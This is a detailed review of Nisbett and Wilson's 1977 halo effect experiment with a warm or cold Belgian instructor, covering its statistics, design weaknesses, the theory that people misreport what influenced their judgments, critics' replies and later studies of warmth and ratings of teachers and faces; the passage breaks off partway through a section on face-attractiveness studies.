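# Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 halo effect experiment and people's unawareness of their own biases

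## The experiment: what the students saw, how they rated and what they denied

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall opinion of a person to influence judgments of that person's separate attributes. For example, someone who likes a new colleague may come to find the colleague better looking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, tested the effect by showing students one of two videotaped interviews with the same college instructor (*The Halo Effect*, 1977). He was warm and friendly on one tape and cold and distant on the other. Most students who saw the warm tape found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold tape found them irritating, along with his accent. When asked, most students said that liking or disliking him had not affected these ratings.

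A judge's global evaluation is how much the judge likes or dislikes a person overall. An attribute rating is a judgment of one feature of the person, in this experiment his appearance, mannerisms or accent.

### Why correlated ratings could not settle the matter

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in an article on what he called a constant error in psychological ratings. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reproduces some of his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets on a US Army scale, and the judge's ratings of intelligence correlated +.58 with ratings of leadership, +.51 with physique and +.64 with character. (A correlation of 0 means that two ratings have no linear relation, and +1 means a perfect positive one.) Eight judges rated the same men on general ability as an officer and on flying ability, and the two ratings had an average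 correlation of +.67, which is high for a skill as specialized as flying. Thorndike took such figures as a sign that judges cannot keep their general feeling about a man out of their ratings of his particular qualities.

The same correlations could appear without a halo effect. People with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average, so a judge who rated both accurately would give correlated ratings. Nisbett and Wilson added that judges' differing tastes could also produce the correlations. Suppose that a football player likes hearty, open men and thinks brawny men handsome, while a drama student likes witty men and thinks lean, ascetic men handsome. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both judges' ratings of likability and looks will be correlated, even though the judges disagree about nearly everyone and neither judge's liking has affected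 the judgment of looks. Applied psychologists still used correlations as an index of halo for decades. The review *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) called for a moratorium on the practice in applied research, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true from illusory halo in the figures.

An experiment avoids the problem because the experimenter can change the global evaluation while holding the attributes fixed. Nisbett and Wilson also wanted to know whether the halo effect takes a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, liking someone affects only judgments of attributes that are unknown or ambiguous. People who hear that someone warm and friendly is "impetuous" picture different behavior from people who hear the same word about someone angry and hostile, which is not very surprising, since the word fits both. In the strong form, liking alters judgments even of attributes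 that the judge can observe well. A judge who has looked at a man's face for several minutes doesn't have to guess what it looks like, so if the judge's opinion of the face still changes with the judge's opinion of the man, inference alone can't explain the effect.

Earlier experiments had mostly shown the weak form. Some used lists of adjectives in place of people. Others showed photographs of attractive and unattractive strangers and asked for ratings of their personalities, though a photograph gives almost no information about personality. A 1974 study by David Landy and Harold Sigall came closest to the strong form. Men graded an essay they had read, and the supposed author's looks changed the grades. But the study varied only one attribute and measured opinions of a piece of work, whereas a proper test of the halo effect would vary how much people liked someone and measure their opinions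 of that person.

### Two interviews with one man

Nisbett and Wilson recruited 118 Michigan students from introductory psychology, 62 men and 56 women, and ran them in groups of 6 to 17 without letting them talk to one another. The experimenters used a cover story that gave the students an innocent reason to rate a teacher's looks. They said that the psychology department had recently evaluated its introductory teachers on many dimensions, including physical appearance and mannerisms, and that the study would test whether students who watched a brief video of a teacher would rate him similarly to students who had taken his class for a whole semester.

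All the students first watched a seven-minute filler interview with a bright and pleasant instructor. They then watched the main interview, also about seven minutes long, in which a Belgian instructor answered questions about his approach to teaching. His native language was French, and he spoke English with a fairly pronounced accent. Half the students saw a version in which he acted warm, and the other half saw one in which he acted cold. In the warm version, he said that he encouraged class discussion, found the give and take stimulating and thought that it made students more interested in the lectures. In the cold version, he said that he didn't allow much discussion, because there was "a time to be a student and a time to be a professor."

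The students then rated how much they thought they would like this teacher, on an 8-point scale from "like extremely" to "dislike extremely." Next they rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent, each on an 8-point scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating." The instructions for these three ratings were to say how they thought they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from him.

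After the students had rated the teacher, Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them how much their liking for the teacher had influenced their ratings of the three characteristics. The seven possible answers ran from "much higher" through "had no effect" to "much lower." They asked another 56 students the reverse, how much the three characteristics had influenced their liking for the teacher, also with seven answers and "had no effect" in the middle. The remaining 28 students answered neither question.

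### How far the ratings moved

The acting changed how much students liked the instructor, whose average liking rating was 5.48 among those who saw the warm tape and 3.18 among those who saw the cold one. Ratings of his attributes differed in the same direction. About half of the warm-tape students found his accent appealing, while the overwhelming majority of the cold-tape students found it irritating.

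Nisbett and Wilson reported each comparison as a t value, the difference between the two group averages divided by how much that difference would typically vary by chance. With 118 students, a t of about 2 is conventionally considered statistically significant, and all of their values were far higher. But t grows with the number of participants, so it is a poor measure of how large a difference is. The usual measure is the standardized difference, d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of ratings within a group).

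For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). If the groups are equal and contain N people in total, the square root is 2/√N, so d = 2t/√N. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives this approximation for readers who know only the total sample size. A common variant, d = 2t/√df, replaces N with the degrees of freedom (here the number of students minus two), which changes the answer by less than one percent in a sample of this size.

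| Rating | t | Approximate d | Chance that a random warm-tape student gave the higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 8.62 | 1.6 | 87% |
| Physical appearance | 4.71 | 0.87 | 73% |
| Mannerisms | 4.06 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Accent | 3.78 | 0.70 | 69% |

Only the t values come from Nisbett and Wilson. The other two columns are converted from those values, assuming equal groups. The percentages compare one random student from each group and also assume that the ratings follow a bell curve. By the usual benchmarks, which Lakens warns are arbitrary, a difference of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effects on the attribute ratings were therefore medium to large, and each was roughly half the size of the effect on liking.

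### What the students said had influenced them

Most of the 34 students asked whether liking had affected their attribute ratings said it had not, whichever tape they had seen. The minority who reported an influence were no better informed as a group, since equal numbers thought their overall evaluation had raised their ratings and lowered them. If the students had been aware of the halo effect, those who saw the warm tape would have said "higher" and those who saw the cold tape "lower."

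The 56 students who were asked the reverse question gave more lopsided answers. Those who had seen the warm tape mostly said that the instructor's appearance had not affected how much they liked him, and they split about evenly between "more," "less" and "no effect" on his mannerisms and accent. Those who had seen the cold tape said, on balance, that all three attributes had lowered their liking for him (t = 3.28 for appearance, 2.80 for mannerisms and 2.74 for accent). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students had reversed cause and effect. The experimenters had manipulated liking, and liking had changed the attribute ratings. The students denied that influence, and those who disliked the instructor reported that his attributes had affected their liking instead.

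In interviews afterwards, the experimenters asked the students whether they were quite sure that their overall evaluation of the instructor had not influenced their ratings. Most still denied it, some warily and some heatedly. One woman said, in an exasperated tone, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance," and added that she had stuck with it. Some students who had seemed to admit the influence had meant something else. A man who had reported that his liking influenced his ratings explained, "Actually, I just turned the question around," meaning that he disliked the accent a little and therefore disliked the instructor more. The debriefing did not trouble the students, and Nisbett and Wilson thought this was probably because each of them assumed that the bias affected only other people.

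The data do not fully support the claim that the students got matters backwards, as Nisbett and Wilson partly conceded in a parenthesis. The instructor's appearance, mannerisms and accent might have been unattractive in themselves. In that case, the students who saw the cold tape could have been right that these attributes lowered their liking, and the warm-tape students would have been wrong to think that the attributes made no difference. The accent ratings give this possibility some support, since only about half of the warm-tape students found his accent appealing. An annoying accent can make someone dislike the speaker, and that dislike can make the accent more annoying. The experiment varied the instructor's warmth but not his accent, so it cannot show that the accent had no effect on liking. It does contradict the denial by the other 34 students.

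Nisbett and Wilson left out this concession when they described the experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, an article from the same year that built a general theory of self-report on results like this one. They wrote that the students who saw the cold tape had apparently "precisely inverted the true causal relationship." They also wrote that the warm-tape students had denied that the instructor's attributes had any influence on their liking for him, although those students had divided three ways on his mannerisms and accent.

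Part of the statistical evidence for the students' denial is also weak. Nisbett and Wilson relied partly on the finding that the average reported influence did not differ significantly from zero, but they had put this question to the smaller group, of 34 students. If half of them saw each tape, each average came from about 17 people. In a group that size, an influence as strong as the reverse one that the cold-tape students reported, of the attributes on liking, would have reached significance only a little more than half the time. The pattern of answers is better evidence, because most students reported no effect and the rest reported effects in both directions.

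The majority could have been right that their feelings about the man didn't affect how they rated his appearance, but only if the effect on the other students was large. The halo effect is a difference between group averages, so a few very suggestible students could in principle have produced it. If only four students in ten were open to the influence, their appearance ratings would have to differ between the tapes by around two standard deviations to produce the overall difference. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect for a seven-minute video.

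### Where the design is weak

These results depend on the instructor's attributes having been the same on both tapes, but he was playing two roles and might have smiled more in one of them. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 further students, supposedly for a study of nonverbal communication. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms only trivially higher on the warm tape (t below 1 for both), and Nisbett and Wilson concluded that neither differed between the tapes.

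A nonsignificant result from 34 people is not enough to show that ratings of the two silent tapes were the same. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles and estimated that between 76% and 85% of psychology articles that discuss a nonsignificant finding treat it as showing no effect. The check could have missed a real difference because its statistical power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was low. With 17 students per tape and the usual significance threshold, the power to detect a difference as large as the original one was roughly 0.7 for appearance and a little over 0.5 for mannerisms. The conventional minimum is 0.8, which the check would have reached only for a difference of about one standard deviation.

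The silent-tape differences were well short of significance, with t values below 1. If the picture alone had produced the whole original difference in ratings, a t below 1 would have occurred only about 6% of the time for appearance and about 12% for mannerisms. Smiles and frowns are therefore unlikely to explain the entire result for appearance, though the evidence is weaker for mannerisms. The check is much weaker evidence against their explaining part of the result. If the visible difference in the instructor's appearance had been half the size of the original effect, a t below 1 would have occurred nearly 40% of the time.

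The silent tape could not be used to check the accent, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the instructor might have sounded less harsh when he played the warm role. It was also an incomplete check on his mannerisms, because some of them were verbal. A student could reasonably count a curt tone or an impatient pause as a mannerism, and neither would be noticeable without sound. Physical appearance is therefore the best supported of the three results.

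The experiment also had no neutral interview, in which the instructor was neither warm nor cold, so it can't show whether warmth raised the ratings, coldness lowered them, or both. A neutral tape would also have helped with the concession about the cold-tape students, by showing how appealing the man's accent and looks were to people with no strong feelings about him. In addition, every student had just watched a filler interview with a pleasant instructor, and the contrast may have made the cold one seem worse than he would have seemed alone.

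The experiment used only one instructor, a Belgian, so its results can be generalized from the 118 students to others like them, but not from him to other people. His looks and accent may have been middling enough that opinions could easily differ. Viewers might agree that a strikingly handsome man was attractive however he behaved.

Each student saw only one version of the instructor. To answer the influence question correctly, a student had to judge, without a comparison, how the same face would have looked if the instructor had been nicer. Nihm (1984) made this point somewhat ironically in *Self-reports on mental processes*, describing the ideal way to prove that people lack self-insight as asking them to identify a manipulation when each has seen only one version of it. This suggests that the task was harder than it sounds, but it doesn't justify the students' answers, since they could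 have said they were unsure and most insisted on their answers instead. Some students may also have suspected the influence but been unwilling to admit to something so unfair. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that in some of their other studies, people might have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and the same may be true here.

The wording of the attribute ratings raises a different problem. Students were predicting how they would feel about the instructor's accent during a course he taught. A foreign accent may well be more irritating over a semester when the speaker distrusts his students, and a student who predicts this has not misjudged the accent. On this reading, liking the instructor is a legitimate part of the rating. The strong halo effect was supposed to distort judgments of things people can plainly see or hear, but "appealing" and "irritating" describe the listener's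 reaction at least as much as the sound. Nisbett and Wilson could have come closer to testing the strong form by asking how heavy the accent was or how easy it was to follow. This objection weakens their finding about awareness less. If students' feelings about the accent properly depended on their feelings about the man, the accurate answer to the question about influence was that liking had affected their ratings, yet most students said it had not.

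## Why people misreport what influenced them

If the students weren't aware of the halo effect, they must have based their answers about what influenced them on something else. Nisbett and Wilson proposed a source for such answers in *Telling More Than We Can Know*.

Nisbett and Wilson began by distinguishing the result of a mental process from the process itself. Someone asked for their mother's maiden name thinks of it at once but can't say how they remembered it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people are no better at observing the processes behind their likes and choices, and that the fluent explanations people give for these come from another source.

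In Nisbett and Wilson's account, a stimulus affects a person's response, as the instructor's coldness affected ratings of his accent. The person has no introspective access, meaning direct awareness of the process that produced the response. When asked to explain it, the person therefore relies on an implicit causal theory, a prior belief about what usually causes such responses. If the stimulus seems a plausible cause, the person says it had an influence, and otherwise denies it. This answer is a causal self-report, a statement about what influenced one's own judgment or choice. Giving it may feel like introspection even when it is only a judgment of plausibility.

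People learn some of these causal theories as explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed") and absorb others from their culture without anyone stating them. They also form some from experience, or improvise one when a cause and an effect seem to go together. Most of the theories may be correct in general, but people misreport what influenced them when they apply one to a case that had a different cause.

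Nisbett and Wilson's account allows for accurate self-reports. If a stranger hits someone and walks away, the victim will correctly explain why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would report the real cause correctly when it was noticeable and plausible and had few plausible rivals. They also predicted that people would generally be no more accurate about themselves than an outsider who had only heard the situation described.

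### Stockings, a power saw and a brand of detergent

Nisbett and Wilson found the best-known evidence by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers' opinions of clothes through smell. They noticed that the clothes' position mattered. In one study, 52 passersby examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

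Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position had this effect. They suggested that shoppers habitually wait to choose until they have seen everything, which would favor the last item. If so, position mattered only because it set the order in which shoppers inspected the items. A shopper who found no difference between the pairs and settled for the last one could honestly deny that position had influenced the choice, but would still have been wrong to cite a difference in quality.

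The theory also implies that people will say they were influenced by things that had no effect, if those things seem like plausible influences. Ninety students watched a documentary, some while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. In another study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut changed the average emotional impact by less than a tenth of a point on a 7-point scale, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. When students who had read the cut version saw the missing lines, they predicted almost the same effect that the other students had reported.

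Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors. In one experiment, 81 men memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The men almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason, and gave explanations like "My mother uses Tide." But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of the men who gave it after memorizing the pairs didn't need the prompt, and their explanations may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that a stimulus can contribute to a response while something else matters more.

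Nisbett and Wilson also conceded that they had chosen the situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them. They added that most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, while many they expected to have no effect did influence people. This makes it less likely that they rigged the result, but the situations still weren't a representative sample, so the studies can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also said the studies can't show that people could never report accurately, for example with coaching or if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgment.

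### The job applicant

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions in a single experiment. Women read a long file on a woman applying to work as a counselor in a crisis center. The experimenters varied five things independently. Four were details that the file either included or left out: that the applicant was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her or a different applicant.

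The readers rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. They then reported how each factor had influenced each rating. Because different readers saw different files, Nisbett and Bellows could calculate the actual average effect of a factor by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. A separate group read no file and answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was quite attractive would influence their liking for that person.

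| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Nisbett and Bellows had expected accurate reports for intelligence, because the culture has clear rules about what counts as evidence of it, such as good grades but not spilled coffee. The observers did just as well on intelligence as the readers, with a correlation of .98 between their answers and the true effects. For the other three judgments, the readers' reports were close to useless, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. The two groups could have agreed on intelligence because both were right, but since they also made the same mistakes, they were probably drawing on the same beliefs.

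The correlations are less precise than they look because each compares averages for only five factors. Treating those five as a sample of all the factors that might influence such a judgment gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −.94 to +.79 around the correlation of −.31. The experiment gives good evidence that reports about intelligence were accurate, but only weak evidence of how inaccurate the other reports were.

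In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected to the use of averages, which discard differences between individuals. They obtained the data and compared each reader's ratings with her own reports. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), the correlations were small but significant. Readers who reported that an item had influenced them tended to have above-average ratings on that item. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence of access to mental processes.

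Both findings can be true, because readers could all have misjudged how much the spilled coffee mattered while the ones it affected most still reported the largest influence. The inaccurate averages still mean that something was wrong with the reports, since accurate reports would have produced accurate averages. The small correlations don't establish that readers were introspecting. A reader could have noticed that she had given the applicant a high rating and inferred that the favorable details must have impressed her.

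### Why didn't "love is blind" help?

The theory explains much of what the students said about the Belgian instructor. Students who asked themselves what usually determines a rating of someone's looks would have thought of the instructor's face rather than his opinion of class discussion, and so would have denied that liking him affected their rating. The theory also explains why students who disliked him said that his accent had contributed, since a grating accent is a familiar reason for disliking someone.

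People have a theory that liking someone can affect how they judge that person's traits. "Love is blind" is a proverb, and most people know someone who sees no flaw in a new partner. The experimenters also asked students directly whether liking the instructor had affected their ratings, so students didn't have to think of this influence themselves. Most students still didn't apply the theory, though it would have given them the right answer.

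People may misreport what influenced them because they associate such effects with love and not with milder feelings. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people expect causes to resemble their effects in size, so a mild reaction to a teacher in a seven-minute video may seem far too small to change how a face looks. This defense is reasonable but also convenient, since there was no measure of what the students found plausible.

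Another reason, which creates a difficulty for Nisbett and Wilson's theory, comes from interviews they reported. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took a placebo pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling, and then received electric shocks. They tolerated four times as much current as people who couldn't blame a pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and said that many people would probably react that way, but that they hadn't. The psychologist Elliot Aronson told Nisbett and Wilson he had heard the same from his own participants.

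If self-reports came only from beliefs about people in general, anyone who accepted the explanation for other people should have accepted it for themselves. The participants seem to have used additional information. Perhaps they searched their memory for a thought about the pill, found none and concluded that the pill had not affected them. A student who had never consciously thought "I like him, so his accent must be pleasant" could have made the same mistake. The student would have remembered accurately but wrongly assumed that an influence must produce a conscious thought.

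An observer group would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the halo experiment had none. Nisbett and Wilson could have described the two tapes to other students and asked whether liking a teacher would affect ratings of his looks. If most had said no, the viewers' denials would have fitted a shared theory well. If most had said yes, at least about other people, the viewers must have been relying on something else. The experiment shows that people were wrong about an influence, but it doesn't show where their answers came from.

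### Could better questions get better answers?

Smith and Miller also argued that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position, because accurate reports would count as correct guesses from a causal theory and inaccurate ones as wrong guesses. This is less of a problem where researchers say in advance which causes are plausible, as Nisbett and Bellows did for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson also offered a standard that their theory could fail. They said a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's report based on a general description of the situation.

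Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people may know more than observers about their own past reactions, what they were paying attention to and what they intended. They called this knowledge of mental "content," not access to "process." Smith and Miller complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined a mental process. Without a definition, a defender of the theory can attribute any advantage people have over observers to content, which makes comparison with observers a harder standard to apply.

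*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes the related objection that similarity between participants' and observers' answers is a confounded test of whether participants were guessing. The problem is clearest for the intelligence ratings. A reader who remembered being impressed by the applicant's grades and an observer who assumed that grades matter would give the same answer, so their agreement can't show that the reader was guessing.

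Other critics thought the experimenters had asked for something people could not have remembered. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, proposed that people can report information they paid attention to, as long as it is still in short-term memory or the question helps them retrieve it. Reports should therefore be best when people think aloud during a task or describe a specific episode immediately afterwards. They should be worse after a delay, or when the question prompts people to explain their behavior without consulting their memory of it.

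In the halo experiment the delay was short, but each student saw only one version of the instructor and so had no comparison to remember. Ericsson and Simon made this criticism of all experiments that put different people in different conditions.

Nisbett and Lee Ross replied in 1980 that "life itself has a between design," as MacCoun quoted them. People meet a warm Belgian instructor or a cold one, never two physically identical men who differ only in warmth. This is a good defense of the experiment's relevance, because people who judge a job candidate or a teacher don't see the alternative version either. It gives less support to the claim that people lack introspective access, since critics had argued that the design didn't give introspection a fair chance.

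Ericsson and Simon also reinterpreted one of Nisbett and Wilson's favorite examples, an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum, but even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint. The others felt that the solution came to them all at once, and may have had no intermediate thought to remember. This explanation works less well for another of Maier's results. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, and all of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging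 cord had played any role.

Several researchers tried to give people a fairer test by having each person make many judgments. MacCoun described an experiment by White (1980) in which people rated how much they would like 32 fictitious individuals. Those who reported the influences on their ratings immediately were more accurate on three of the traits than those who reported a week later, which suggests that they remembered something that later faded. The difference disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done. In a 1982 study by Kraut and Lewis, participants knew in advance that they would have to report what influenced them. Their reports correlated .42 with the actual influences, but only .15 after the researchers statistically removed what naive observers would have expected, so an outsider could have achieved most, but not all, of their accuracy.

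Other results favored Nisbett and Wilson. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, the women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical associations in their records, and observers held nearly the same beliefs as the women. Ericsson and Simon's theory can account for this, since two months is a long time to remember the reasons for a particular day's mood. MacCoun tried to make people's reports more accurate by asking some students to think aloud, and others to pay careful attention, as they rated 32 people. The students' reports were better than chance, but neither instruction made a significant difference.

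### Choices that people could describe

In a much larger test, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) compared people's accounts of their choices with mathematical models of those choices. The five studies had 1,144 participants in the final analysis. In the first two, each participant made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes, using a table that listed nine attributes of each home, such as size and kitchen quality. In the third, people chose between real movies, and at the end had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

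The basic model assumes that people add up the attributes of each option after weighting them by importance. If xᵢ is an option's score on attribute i and wᵢ is the weight that a person gives to that attribute, the option's value is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.75 to size, 0.20 to the kitchen and nothing to the rest. A home that scores 0.9 on size and 0.2 on its kitchen has a value of 0.715, and one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 has a value of 0.555, so this person should usually choose the bigger home. The researchers worked backwards from the 100 choices to find the weights that best explained them. They also tested whether people had simplified the task by using only one attribute, weighting all the attributes they cared about equally, or noting only which option was better on each attribute. Only about 40% of participants used the full model without any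 of these shortcuts. Morris and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used the full model.

After choosing, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and those in the model was .80 in the first study of homes, .86 in the second and .57 for movies. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75, .82 and .52. Reports of the overall method were less accurate. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their exact combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

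The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and other experts to predict the average correlation for the homes. Their average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80.

Accurate self-reports alone wouldn't contradict Nisbett and Wilson, because outsiders might do as well. In the last two studies, Morris and colleagues therefore paired each new participant with someone who had already made the choices. These observers saw all of that person's choices and earned more money the more accurately they described them. They had far more information than Nisbett and Bellows's observers. Even so, their average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for movies, which was .17 and .25 lower than for the people who had made the choices. They were also less likely to identify the correct combination of shortcuts.

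This is evidence of awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, and strong evidence against the idea that people explain their choices only by guessing what people in general would do. It doesn't prove that the participants observed their own decision processes. They might, for example, have known from past experience that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers demographically similar to their partners did no better than other observers. The second check is weak, since two people of the same age and background can want very different homes. Participants might also have decided early on to choose by size and remembered that decision. Nisbett and Wilson would have called this knowledge of an intention, while Ericsson and Simon would have expected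 people to be able to report it.

The task made it much easier for people to know what influenced them than the halo experiment did. The table listed every possible influence, and each was a sensible reason for choosing a home or a movie. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, had to wait seven seconds before each choice and saw the attributes vary over 100 trials. The students who watched the Belgian instructor rated his appearance once and had no reason to monitor how they arrived at the rating. The influence also differed in kind. Someone who picks a home for its size is using size as a reason, but the instructor's warmth made his face seem more appealing without students using it as a reason.

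Morris and colleagues recognized that their results might not apply to choices about people, where someone may prefer not to know about a bias or not to admit it. They suggested a harder test, in which researchers would use subtle visual cues to alter people's choices and see whether they could report the change. In a comparable test of the halo effect, each student would rate many instructors whose warmth varied independently of their looks, then estimate how much liking had shifted the ratings. Observers who saw the same tapes and ratings could try to estimate that shift too.

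## Later tests of the effect of liking on ratings

Researchers have tested the halo experiment's three findings to different degrees. They have often tested whether a teacher's warmth changes how students rate him. They have done less work on whether it changes ratings of features students can plainly see or hear, and hardly any on whether students deny its influence.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 1977 procedure. The existing reruns are school coursework, such as a project on the revision website InThinking in which high school students rated the appearance of an interviewee who acted warm or cold.

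Many newer studies of "the halo effect" test something different from what Nisbett and Wilson tested, because some psychologists now use the term more narrowly. Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues (2023), in *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again*, reserve it for judgments of dimensions about which no information is available, and note that Nisbett and Wilson used it more broadly. By this definition, it isn't a halo effect if liking someone makes you find their face more attractive while you can plainly see it. *Reevaluating the beautiful is moral stereotype* reports a typical result of the narrower kind. People credited highly attractive women with better moral character than moderately attractive women (d = 0.43), with no significant difference for men. Looks are little evidence of moral character, so people were guessing favorably about something they lacked information on. Evidence for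 this weak halo effect doesn't establish the strong one, in which liking changes judgments of things people can see for themselves.

### Teachers with a warm or cold reputation

The best-known classroom test of warmth predates the tape experiment. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing an imaginary person, and found that replacing "warm" with "cold" changed their whole impression. Harold Kelley, in *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons* (1950), tried the same two words on a real person. Before a substitute instructor arrived, 55 men in three sections of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology read a short note about him. All the notes described him as industrious, critical, practical and determined, but half also called him "very warm" and the other half "rather cold." The students didn't know there were two versions.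 After the instructor led a 20-minute discussion and left, they rated him on 15 scales.

Students who had read "very warm" rated him as significantly more considerate, informal, sociable, popular, good-natured, humorous and humane. The two groups' average ratings differed by 3.3 points on considerateness but by only 0.3 on intelligence. Because the differences were so uneven, Kelley thought a general good feeling about the man could not explain all of them, and suggested that students had inferred the qualities most closely related to warmth. The note may also have affected their behavior, since 56% of the "warm" group joined the discussion, compared with 32% of the "cold" group. Chance alone would produce a difference that large between 5% and 10% of the time.

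Kelley's method avoids one weakness of the tapes because students with different notes watched the same man in the same room. He couldn't have smiled more for one group, except perhaps when replying to those who spoke. But students got information about him from the notes, as well as a reason to like him. A student who has heard from people who know a man that he is cold has some reason to interpret his behavior that way. Several students given the "cold" note called one instructor intolerant, while several given the "warm" note called him "unyielding in principle," which could describe the same conduct.

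The notes had less influence when the instructor's character was obvious. Kelley used two instructors, and one was so self-assured that both groups rated him as proud, with no significant difference. The experiment shows that expecting a teacher to be warm changes how students rate him. It gives little support to the strong halo effect, because Kelley didn't ask about looks or voice and the students didn't accept the label when the evidence against it was clear.

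Widmeyer and Loy (1988), in *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, repeated Kelley's manipulation with 240 university students, who heard a deliberately neutral lecture from a man posing as a visiting professor. Students who expected a warm person rated him as a more effective teacher and as more sociable, more humorous, less formal and less irritable. The researchers also told half of the students that he was a professor of physical education and the others that he was a social psychologist. This description did not affect the ratings. This larger study supports the finding that expecting a teacher to be warm affects how students rate him.

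These students rated a stranger after one meeting. In *A "classic" revisited* (1999), researchers at the Hebrew University followed students through a whole course. They gave the students made-up "warm" or "cold" information about their real introductory psychology professors. The students evaluated the course before they had seen the professor, after 30 minutes of an introductory lecture, and at the end of the semester.

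The information had strong effects before the students met their professor. They expected the "warm" professor to be more lenient and rated him higher on the social parts of the evaluation. In one professor's larger courses, however, the "cold" version scored higher on the academic parts. A simple halo effect can't explain this, since it should have raised all the ratings together. Perhaps students thought a cold professor would be serious.

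Most of the differences disappeared after 30 minutes, and practically all had gone by the end of the semester. The effect of a false reputation therefore didn't last once students had seen enough of the person. The effect in the tape experiment might not have faded as quickly, because the Belgian instructor's coldness was in his own answers. A teacher who kept behaving that way all semester would keep giving students reasons to dislike him.

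The later study most similar to the tape experiment is *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction*, in which 537 students at three American universities watched one of two 15-minute lectures. The same man gave both lectures in the same words, but in one he made good eye contact and varied his intonation, and in the other he made poor eye contact and spoke in a monotone. The researchers designed these changes to affect five items on a 28-item checklist, such as enthusiasm and confidence. Ratings on the other 23 items differed about as much, with an average effect size (d) of 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the five.

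This is good evidence that students' judgments of one of a teacher's qualities affect their judgments of others, but weaker evidence that they misjudge what they can see. One of the 23 items was about punctuality and managing class time, and nobody can tell from a short recording whether a lecturer usually arrives late. Students could answer "not applicable," and more of them did for the 23 items than for the five, but those who gave a rating may have been guessing. Also, the experiment varied the lecturer's teaching skill, which affects more than how much students like a teacher.

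### Faces and essays that judges could examine

The best recent evidence on ratings of looks comes from Niimi and Goto (2023), *Good conduct makes your face attractive*. Participants in Japan read a description of someone who had either returned the money from a lost purse or stolen it, and who either always or never asked permission before borrowing things. They rated the person's character, then saw a photograph and rated the face. In the first experiment, 65 students gave higher attractiveness ratings to the faces of people described as honest. The benefit seemed equally large for faces that other people had already rated as attractive and for those rated as unattractive.

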